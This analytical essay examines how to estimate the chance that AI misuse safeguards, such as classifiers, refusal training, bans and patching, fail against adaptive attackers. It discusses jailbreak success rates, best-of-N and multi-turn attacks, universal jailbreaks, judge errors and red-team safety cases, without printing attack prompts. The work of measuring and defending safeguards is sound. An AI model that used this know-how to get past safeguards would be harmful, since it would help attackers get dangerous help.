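# Estimating the probability that misuse safeguards fail against adaptive attackers

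## What safeguards do and what it means for them to fail

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or deters people from getting seriously harmful help from an AI model, such as working guidance on a biological weapon or code for an attack on a power grid. The companies that build the most capable models depend on safeguards because some of these models could give such help without them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released a model that it judges able to find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards.

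Tests do not directly measure how likely such safeguards are to fail in use. A test yields the share of attacks that worked, the hours somebody spent attacking, or a count of breaks. People deciding whether to release a model need to know the chance that, over months of use by a very large public, somebody with bad intentions gets the help the safeguards are meant to block. Researchers disagree about how to estimate that chance from test results, and some doubt that anyone can. Hardly anyone expects it to be zero. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no company can currently make a model that resists every attack. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that the British government's testers found a way past every system they tried.

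### One request, layer by layer

Those testers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. Access safeguards keep a dangerous person from reaching the system, system safeguards keep someone who has reached it from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and maintenance safeguards keep both working over time. All three can apply to a single request.

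Suppose a user with no training in biology wants help with a dangerous pathogen. The user first needs an account, and may have to pass an identity check to get one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks identities mainly to make it harder for banned users to return under another name. OpenAI also uses vetting to grant access, reserving its most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities for people and organisations it has verified.

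When a user sends a request, an input classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into harmful and harmless, checks it and may block it. If the request gets through, the model itself may decline because of its refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. If the model starts to answer anyway, an output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of such classifiers built at Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports weaknesses in a pair whose output classifier checked answers without the request, and replaces the pair with a classifier that judges the request and answer together.

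Classifiers miss some harmful exchanges and block some innocent ones, and a developer can reduce the misses by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably innocent requests that the company blocks on purpose, and reports that Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, than for any earlier release. Customers leave a product that keeps refusing them, which limits how many false alarms a developer can accept. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

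Some layers act only after the exchange. Logging lets the developer look for patterns that no single message would show. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 for this reason, though this somewhat strained relations with its customers. The developer can then ban the account of a user who keeps trying. For businesses that build products on GPT-5, OpenAI says that repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email, and that if they continue past a set period, usually seven days, the business loses access to the model. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. Those figures cover every kind of policy violation, so readers can infer very little from them about how many people sought help with a weapon.

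The last layer is patching, which means fixing a weakness once the developer knows about it. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with newly found attacks. A real case took longer. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had trained a new classifier by the end of the month. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding work more often.

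### What counts as a break

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, but exact definitions vary. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it consistently works on a majority of the test questions in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set a much stricter standard, requiring a recipe that turns any question into one that the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards.

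Developers look for jailbreaks by engaging a red team, people or programs whose job is to break the safeguards. They may also run a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment to outsiders who report a working break. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides whether a given response was a success for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of tested attacks that the judge counts as successes.

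Such a rate applies only to a particular set of attacks, a particular set of requests and a particular judge. The tests by Cunningham and colleagues show how much these choices matter. Their red-teamers had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models judged each response by counting how many criteria it met from a list they had written for that question. A response succeeded if it scored at least half of what a model without safeguards scored, and an attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions was classed as a "high-risk vulnerability". Red-teamers sent 695,000 queries against the older classifier pair and found 13 such vulnerabilities. Only four of them succeeded on all eight questions, so requiring eight successes instead of six would reduce the count from 13 to four. By the majority standard of 2025,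 all 13 would seem to be universal.

The choice of attacks matters as much. On the set of cybersecurity jailbreaks in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates help compare the two models, but neither is the probability that an attacker fails. OpenAI cautions that the prompts in a similar fixed test in its system card were written by attacker programs to beat its earlier models, so those models' low scores do not represent ordinary traffic. A fixed set of prompts also does not measure how well safeguards withstand an adaptive attacker, who studies them, learns from failures and changes method.

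### Four different probabilities

The chance that a safeguard fails can mean the chance that one attempt succeeds, that one attacker succeeds, that at least one attacker succeeds during a deployment, or that harm follows. These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1 in 10,000. An attacker who makes n independent attempts fails every time with probability (1 − p)^n, and so succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 attempts, that is about 9.5%. If 100 such attackers try independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.905^100, or roughly 1 in 22,000, so at least one will almost certainly succeed.

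That third number, the deployment failure probability, is the chance that at least one attacker of a stated kind gets the blocked help over a stated period of real use. To lower it to 1% in this example, with 100,000 attempts in all, the developer would need a per-attempt rate of about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times lower than the rate that seemed safe.

Refusal training and classifiers lower p, while bans and identity checks lower n. If a ban stopped every attacker after 20 attempts and none of them could open a new account, each would have a 0.2% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeded would be about 18%. The model and classifiers would be unchanged, so a test of the classifiers alone would not detect this improvement.

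It is not always clear which probability a published figure represents. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack a model working for an innocent user. Prompt injection is a different problem from misuse, but success rates are calculated in the same way. OpenAI reports attack success rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where each rate is the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. Astra's average rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 0.6%, if attacks rarely succeed more than once in the same scenario, to 8.5%, if every attempt succeeds in any scenario where one does.

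A break does not necessarily lead to harm. The model's help may be poor. Cunningham and colleagues put graduate-level science questions to Claude Opus 4, which got 74.2% right in normal use but only 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of jailbreak. They conclude from the gap between the two jailbreak scores that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce the model's ability less. An attacker may also need repeated, tailored help over many steps. OpenAI hypothesizes that this is true in biology, so it is less concerned there about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards. The help may also be available elsewhere. When Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws without any special method. This is a developer's account of a break in its own product, but Anthropic named the models, so others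 can check the claim.

This last step depends on uplift, the increase in expected harm that a deployed model causes compared with a world without it. In the invented example, if 1 in 100 successful attackers went on to cause a disaster they could not have caused otherwise, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 9%, even though at least one attacker would almost certainly break the safeguards. Harm can also occur without anything a tester would record as a jailbreak. For example, one threat OpenAI considers is a user who combines individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful.

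### Why attempts are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. In practice they do, so its results can be too high or too low.

The formula can overstate how much repeating an attack helps. Suppose the rate of 1 in 10,000 arises because one in every 10,000 attack ideas works for anyone who tries it and the rest never work. An attacker who sends the same idea 1,000 times then has a 0.01% chance of success, rather than the 9.5% the formula gave. Trying ten ideas a hundred times each raises the chance to 0.1%. If a hundred attackers all try the same ten ideas, the chance that any of them succeeds is still 0.1%. Real models vary their answers from one run to the next, so repeating an attack helps somewhat, but a million queries from people with few ideas may be a much smaller test than it looks.

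Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker again starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, but feedback from the failures doubles that chance after every 200 attempts. By the last 200 of the 1,000 attempts, the chance per attempt has reached 1 in 625, and the chance of at least one success over the whole run is about 46%. A tester who stopped after the first 200 attempts would have seen no sign of this increase and would have reported that the safeguard holds 9,999 times in 10,000.

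Sharing a jailbreak can increase the number of attackers who get through without changing the deployment failure probability. In the independent version of the example, nine or ten of the hundred attackers get through, each with a separate discovery. If the first to succeed posts a universal jailbreak, all hundred can get through. The deployment had already failed at the first discovery, but about ten times as many people can now get dangerous help. The person who makes the discovery need not be an attacker. Clymer and colleagues point out that after launch a much larger pool of people can look for ways around the safeguards, and that some who intend no harm may find a jailbreak and pass it on to those who do. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic accordingly scores both how many tasks a technique works on and how easily someone could obtain it. The score for ease of access ranges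 from zero for a technique that takes months of specialist work to full marks for one that is public.

Independence is still a common assumption because the calculations are hard without it. Clymer and colleagues adopt it in their risk model, where an attempt is a whole project lasting more than two weeks. They concede that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They separately simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears.

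A safety valve might stick once in 10,000 uses because of wear or dirt. Nobody is searching for the conditions that make it stick, and when one valve sticks, valves in other plants keep working. An engineer who has tested thousands of valves can therefore predict with some confidence how the next thousand will behave. A model's safeguard is harder to predict because attackers search for its weak points, which are there from the day of release whether or not anyone knows of them, and every user faces the same copy. The safeguard fails when somebody finds a weak point. The finder can then reuse it, perhaps with success nearly every time, until the developer repairs it. The time between discovery and repair is the exposure window. Attacks in a test might succeed once in 10,000 attempts before the discovery and almost 10,000 times in 10,000 after it, even though the safeguard itself has not changed.

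A measured failure rate therefore depends on who is searching as well as on the safeguard, unlike the failure rate of a valve. Cunningham and colleagues recorded five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one of their newer systems, and none of the five met the threshold on all eight questions. But expert red-teamers from outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

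Researchers and developers have drawn different lessons from this. Some hold that attack success rates, measured over enough attempts, follow patterns regular enough to extrapolate to the scale of a deployment. Others would measure the time or money an attacker must spend to get harmful requests answered, and ask whether real attackers would spend that much. A third group assumes that some attackers will succeed, and looks at how quickly the developer notices and repairs the damage. Anthropic and its industry partners propose grading each break by its severity, without assigning a probability. The most sceptical argue that any probability is misleading here, because attackers can study the defence before choosing their attack.

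## The view that success rates can be measured and extrapolated

One argument for using attack success rates is that they are easy to measure. A developer can send a model a thousand harmful requests overnight, have a program judge the replies, and send the same requests again after every change to the safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that scores current models in roughly this way. The index combines four public tests with a fifth that checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques, and it also measures whether they still answer harmless requests.

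Testers can also calculate the uncertainty in a success rate. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the rate is 5%, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. To halve the width of that interval, testers need four times as many attacks. Nobody can do a similar calculation when a red team reports only that a safeguard seemed strong.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore still happen in deployment. Supporters of the rate view answer that failures accumulate in a regular way as attempts increase, so a developer can measure the pattern on a small scale and extrapolate it to a large one.

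### How success grows with the number of tries

If every harmful request has the same chance p of success on each independent try, the share that has never succeeded after n tries is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. With p = 1%, about 37% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 tries, and about 0.004% after 1,000.

Real requests differ in difficulty, and this changes the curve. The easy ones tend to succeed early, so the requests that remain after n tries are mostly those with a chance of success per try below about 1/n. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many requests have very small chances. Suppose the share of requests with a chance below x shrinks in proportion to x^a as x approaches zero, for some positive a. The share that remains after n tries then shrinks in proportion to n^(−a). This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in tries divides the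 remaining share by 10^a.

If the average chance stays at 1% but the chances vary between requests so that a = 0.5 (as in a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5), about 57% of requests remain unanswered after 100 tries, 22% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000. A tester who tried each request once would measure a rate of 1% both in this hypothetical case and in the earlier one, where every request has the same chance. After 1,000 tries per request, about 5,000 times as many requests would remain unanswered in the case where the chances vary.

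A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so it is easy to extend beyond the data. According to Jones and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues found this kind of regularity in 2024 in best-of-N sampling, where a tester makes N attempts at each request and counts the request as broken if any attempt works. The share of broken requests grew predictably with N.

Extending the line requires an assumption about the requests that have not yet succeeded, because 1,000 tries per request cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in a million from zero. If many of these requests can never succeed, the curve flattens out and the forecast is too pessimistic. If all of them have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance per try, the curve eventually becomes exponential and the last requests succeed much sooner than the line predicts.

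### Forecasting the rarest failures

Best-of-N curves describe a fixed list of requests. A developer also has to worry about requests that nobody has written yet, even if only one in a million might work. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, designed a forecasting method for this case.

Jones and colleagues begin by getting more information from failed attacks. A query that the model refuses once looks useless, but if the tester samples the model's answer many times, the same query may turn out to work once in 500 samples. They call this rate the query's elicitation probability. A test with no successes can still yield a range of elicitation probabilities, showing that some queries are much more likely to succeed than others.

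Most of the risk in a deployment comes from the queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds. Among 100,000 queries, the worst should have an elicitation probability of roughly Q(100,000), which a test with 1,000 queries cannot measure directly. To estimate it, the researchers give each query a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with its elicitation probability p. They then turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from short records. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues expect the one known as the Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

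log S(ψ) = d − cψ

Setting S to 1/n gives (log n + d)/c, the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Converting scores back into probabilities shows that −log Q(n) shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/c), again a power law.

The forecast risk can rise quickly with the number of queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10^6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and under the power law it is multiplied by two-thirds again with each further factor of ten. The forecast for the worst query is then about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 among 100,000 and 1 in 15 among a million. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have recorded an attack success rate of zero.

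To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the bell-curve forecasts 72% of the time. This difference is important because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

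Whether a factor of 50 is good enough depends on what the developer needs to decide. The researchers report that 72% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth, as did 86% of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But if the 72% and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses amounted to less than two percentage points, but they would still be a problem for a developer who needs to know whether a failure is practically impossible or merely rare.

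Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries works when a user sends each query once. This is closer to the probability of failure in deployment than their other measures are. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query worked often.

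Most of these results concern the probability that a model writes one exact sentence, a measure the researchers chose because they can compute it in a single pass through the model. An attacker would accept any wording with the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a key term. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the best query would work in more than half of its attempts. These results are encouraging, but the experiment covered only 10,000 queries per substance.

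No experiment in the paper extrapolated across more than about three powers of ten, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion. Jones and colleagues argue that a real deployment needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment of a billion means extrapolating across six powers of ten, and ten points from the test determine the whole line.

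### What a rate estimates

This extrapolation assumes that the success rates in testing and in deployment are the same kind of quantity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often are not. It argues that an attack success rate estimates something beyond the test, just as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival among future patients. Nobody can judge whether the estimate is accurate until it is clear what is being estimated.

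In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, the true attack success probability, α, depends on three choices. The success criterion s separates harmful answers from acceptable ones. The goal distribution D describes which harmful requests attackers make, and how often. The conditions C cover everything else about the attack, such as the attackers' resources, what they know about the system and how they may approach it. The probability also depends on how testers combine attempts, for example by counting a request as broken if any of 50 tries works.

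Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, a doctor would not call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Measurement validity means that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

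Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the testers generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. For the second, they generated one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from the difference in the number of tries.

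Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the same 100 harmful prompts to find out how much the method of counting successes matters. They used two sizes of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and sampled 49 answers per prompt under each of 49 settings that control how the model chooses its words. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed near 20% under all but the most extreme settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries varied widely.

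Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. In one, every prompt has a 20% chance of succeeding per try. In the other, a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do. Both have a single-try rate of 20%, but after 49 tries practically every prompt has succeeded against the first model, while the second is still at 20%. The experiment showed a milder version of this difference. Under some settings, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others moved from practically no chance to a small one. The average single-try rate hardly changed, but the best-of-49 rate rose sharply, because a prompt with a 3% chance per try has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

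Most of a sophisticated jailbreak method's apparent strength may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another group's study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, up to 50 times to the smaller Llama 2. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The other group had reported a success rate of 88% on that model for the best of its 17 methods. The two studies used different judges, so these rates are not strictly comparable.

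The same 160 requests also have a validity problem. Each was supposed to ask for something that AI companies prohibit. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly harmless. A model that answered all ten would appear to have failed every time, though many users would say it had behaved well.

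Readers can seldom fix such problems afterwards, because papers often leave out how they combined attempts, and recalculating a rate under a different rule requires detailed records of every attempt. It is safer to plan a comparison in advance. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed in a controlled comparison of two systems. A company's own before-and-after test can easily meet that standard, but a comparison of rates from different laboratories usually doesn't.

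### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistakes. They miss some real successes and flag some harmless answers. If a judge recognises a share TPR of real successes (the true-positive rate, or sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share FPR of everything else (the false-positive rate), then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

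When successful attacks are rare, a judge's false positives can far outnumber its true positives. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, and 1% of attacks succeed, then out of 1,000 attacks it would correctly flag nine of the ten successes and wrongly flag 297 of the 990 failed attacks. The tester would report 306 successes, a rate of 30.6%, but only nine of them, or about 3%, would be real.

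If the developer improves the safeguard until just 0.1% of attacks succeed, the reported rate falls only from 30.6% to 30.1%. Although the improvement is tenfold, a test of ordinary size could not distinguish this drop from chance.

A tester who knows the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) can calculate the true success rate as α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). This helps when successes are common. When they are rare, the estimate is accurate only if the tester knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the tester believes it is 30% and it is really 31%, a true success rate of 1% is estimated as about 2.7%.

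Judge errors can also favour one system over another. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. OpenAI found a similar problem when it compared the jailbreak resistance of older Claude models with that of its own o3. The Claude models did worse overall, but in one scenario they were on par with o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

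One remedy is to have a second judge check the answers that the first one flags. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, show that this multiplies the judges' likelihood ratios (the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate). The invented judge has a ratio of 3. Adding a second judge of the same quality raises the combined ratio to 9, and the share of real successes among the flagged answers rises from 3% to about 8%, which is still poor. Noumi and colleagues warn that the benefit disappears if the judges make the same mistakes, which seems likely for two language models with similar training. They also warn against recording an answer as a failed attack when the judge could not evaluate it. These answers tend to be the most evasive and severe, so counting them as failures hides the most important cases.

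Judge errors especially affect forecasts of rare events. To measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, a judge must mislabel harmless answers as harmful far less often than that. A method that fits its curve to the ten highest scores will also tend to select queries that the judge gets wrong. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by calculating the probability of an exact sentence, which needs no judge but measures something narrower than harmful help.

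### Single messages and whole conversations

Developers have become more openly critical of simple rates. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Those scores inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

In its recommendations, Anthropic warns that refusal rates can be misleading. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model declining every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people in a crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. A test that recorded only refusals could not distinguish such a response from a failure. Anthropic therefore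 recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals together, checking automatic graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty.

The company is equally critical of single-message tests. People often extract harmful information bit by bit, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. The company prefers a test, described by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, in which one language model plays a user and responds to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate answer.

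Rates from such multi-turn tests are often far higher than single-turn rates. Cisco, which sells network and security products, compared the two for 15 leading commercial models. It used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. CFO Dive reported that success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for conversations. For one model, Cisco reported a single-turn rate of 2.74% and a multi-turn rate of 24.68%. The rates also depended on model settings. Turning on reasoning for one version of Grok reduced its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%.

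A conversation gives the attacker more chances than a single message does, so the higher multi-turn success rate does not by itself show that conversation weakens a model's safeguards. If every request were equally hard, ten independent single-message attempts with a success rate of 2.74% each would produce at least one success about 24% of the time, almost exactly the multi-turn figure. Testers would have to compare conversations with an equal number of single attempts to separate the two explanations. The evidence better supports the Cisco researchers' claim that the single-turn rate is an unreliable proxy for what an attacker can achieve over several turns.

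Some newer tests make the number of chances explicit. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which evaluates AI companions, reports separate rates for conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, and generates 1,300 new dialogues for each length. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL measured how quickly an attack succeeds as well as whether it does. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes their test of 176 harmful tasks for AI agents. For some models, multi-turn attacks completed up to about twice as many tasks as single requests. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026) notes that American and European frameworks call for adversarial testing but do not specify whether testers should use single messages or conversations.

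### What carries over to a deployment

Success rates can be inaccurate as predictions and still rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models behaved differently in production than in comparable tests, but those with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The study concerned models that misbehave on their own, not people who misuse them, so it offers only indirect support. Rankings can also be wrong, as in Cisco's study, where two models that looked strong on single prompts were far weaker in conversations.

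Predicting an absolute number requires more assumptions. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive. Under those conditions, their results are good evidence that a developer can learn something about the next 100,000 queries from the first 1,000. This is useful wherever the same process continues, such as when many people with little skill keep sending variations of familiar requests. A developer can draw test queries from earlier traffic, and Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment.

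A success rate measured with one attack method doesn't necessarily apply to a new one. For example, GPT-6 Astra marked possible military targets in 6% of its responses to simulated drone images, but in 92% after researchers changed how they presented the task, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. More samples of the original task would have narrowed the error bars around 6% without revealing this increase.

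Even a sample of real traffic can miss such a change. If nearly all of a million queries come from familiar attacks that each succeed with a probability of 1 in 100 million, a perfect forecast for those attacks would put the chance of any success at about 1%. But if ten of the queries come from someone with a new method that works half the time, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.9%. A random sample of 1,000 queries would have about a 1% chance of including any of those ten, so the developer would almost certainly fit the curve without them.

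## The view that effort to break is the right measure

Success rates count every attempt equally, whether it is a prompt copied from a forum or a month of an expert's work. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how much work an attacker needs to do to get past a safeguard. A developer who learns that a capable attacker needs eight weeks can compare that with how long attackers are likely to keep trying.

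### From time to effort

The idea is older than language models. Engineers describe the reliability of a machine as its chance of running for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether the security of a computer system could have a similar measure. Time was a poor basis for one, because a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak its defences are.

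They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead of time. They count money, hours, experience and ability as effort, along with work done away from the target, such as studying a similar system. They also count a bribe, which takes no time to offer but is more likely to work the larger it is.

If E is the effort that the next breach requires, the chance that the system withstands an effort of e is

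R(e) = P(E > e)

To estimate the chance of a breach within a year, an owner needs to know both how well the system resists a given amount of effort and how much effort attackers will spend that year. Littlewood and colleagues treated these separately because they saw resistance to a given effort as a property of the system, while the amount of effort depends on who is attacking it.

Littlewood and colleagues were unsure what shape R(e) would have. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, so the chance of success per hour should fall as the ideas run out. But attackers also learn. Someone who has ruled out 900 of 1,000 possible passwords has a 1 in 100 chance with the next guess, up from 1 in 1,000 with the first, and could sell the list of failures to somebody else. If the two effects cancelled out, each hour would carry the same risk, and a thousand independent attackers working for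 an hour each would be as dangerous as one working for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attackers are independent and called for experiments. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment on whether researchers could collect the necessary data.

Effort also lacks an obvious unit. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists education, skill, experience, computing time and working hours among its likely components, and nobody has a way to convert one into another. One solution is to measure effort in money, as Schechter (2002) does in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, which defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it.

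Schechter argued that a company could measure this cost by offering rewards. If it pays $5,000 for a working exploit of a rival's product, breaking that product costs at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price. If it offers $5,000 for every flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop, it can claim that breaking the product costs at least $5,000. The second claim is weaker because it assumes that everyone who could find a flaw for less has heard of the offer and would rather sell to the company than to anyone else.

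### Five principles without a threshold

The UK's AI Security Institute already uses effort to compare AI models. It found that experts took 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on one model as on another released six months earlier. Effort can vary about as much within a single model. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

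These figures show which safeguards are stronger, but not whether five hours is enough. The institute's general advice does not settle that either. AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that together form a step-by-step plan. The institute explains the steps as follows:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
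2. The developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Protection against theft of the model itself falls outside the plan.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, such as red-teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or assess it.
4. The developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch.
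5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. The institute would like outside parties to criticise this justification and the public to see at least a redacted version.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how strong the evidence has to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the question of which measure of a safeguard to use and what threshold to set on it for a given level of risk. The institute and its collaborators gave one answer in Clymer and colleagues' paper, which measures evasion cost, the time an attacker needs to get a given number of harmful requests answered, and converts it into expected harm.

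### Measuring the cost of evasion

Clymer and colleagues present their method as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer has concluded from expert assessments that its assistant could add serious risk in only one way, by helping novices make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The developer must show that this added risk stays below a threshold.

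The developer first assembles a set of requests that such a novice would make. The set should cover every stage of the project in realistic proportions. The developer can draw on experts and on studies of how much models help novices to choose the requests. If some are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones but must justify the substitution, for instance by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly. The team that builds the safeguards does not see the set, so it cannot tune them to the test.

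A red team then tries to get the information behind each request, using any wording and as many conversations as its members want. At most once every five minutes, they submit what they have extracted, and a grader scores it between 0 and 1 according to how much of the unguarded model's help it contains. They see every score, whereas a novice with a wrong answer might discover the mistake only after losing weeks in a laboratory.

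Several other conditions favour the red team. Its members can begin with the easiest requests, although a real project would need answers in a certain order. They can use any resource a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks published or sold by others. Contractors with a record of breaking safeguards receive a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty hunters are paid only for requests they get answered. No contractor may own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

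The test also has to include patching. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through every request in an afternoon, before the developer's daily update. A novice would have little use for so many answers at once, because each one leads to further work. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

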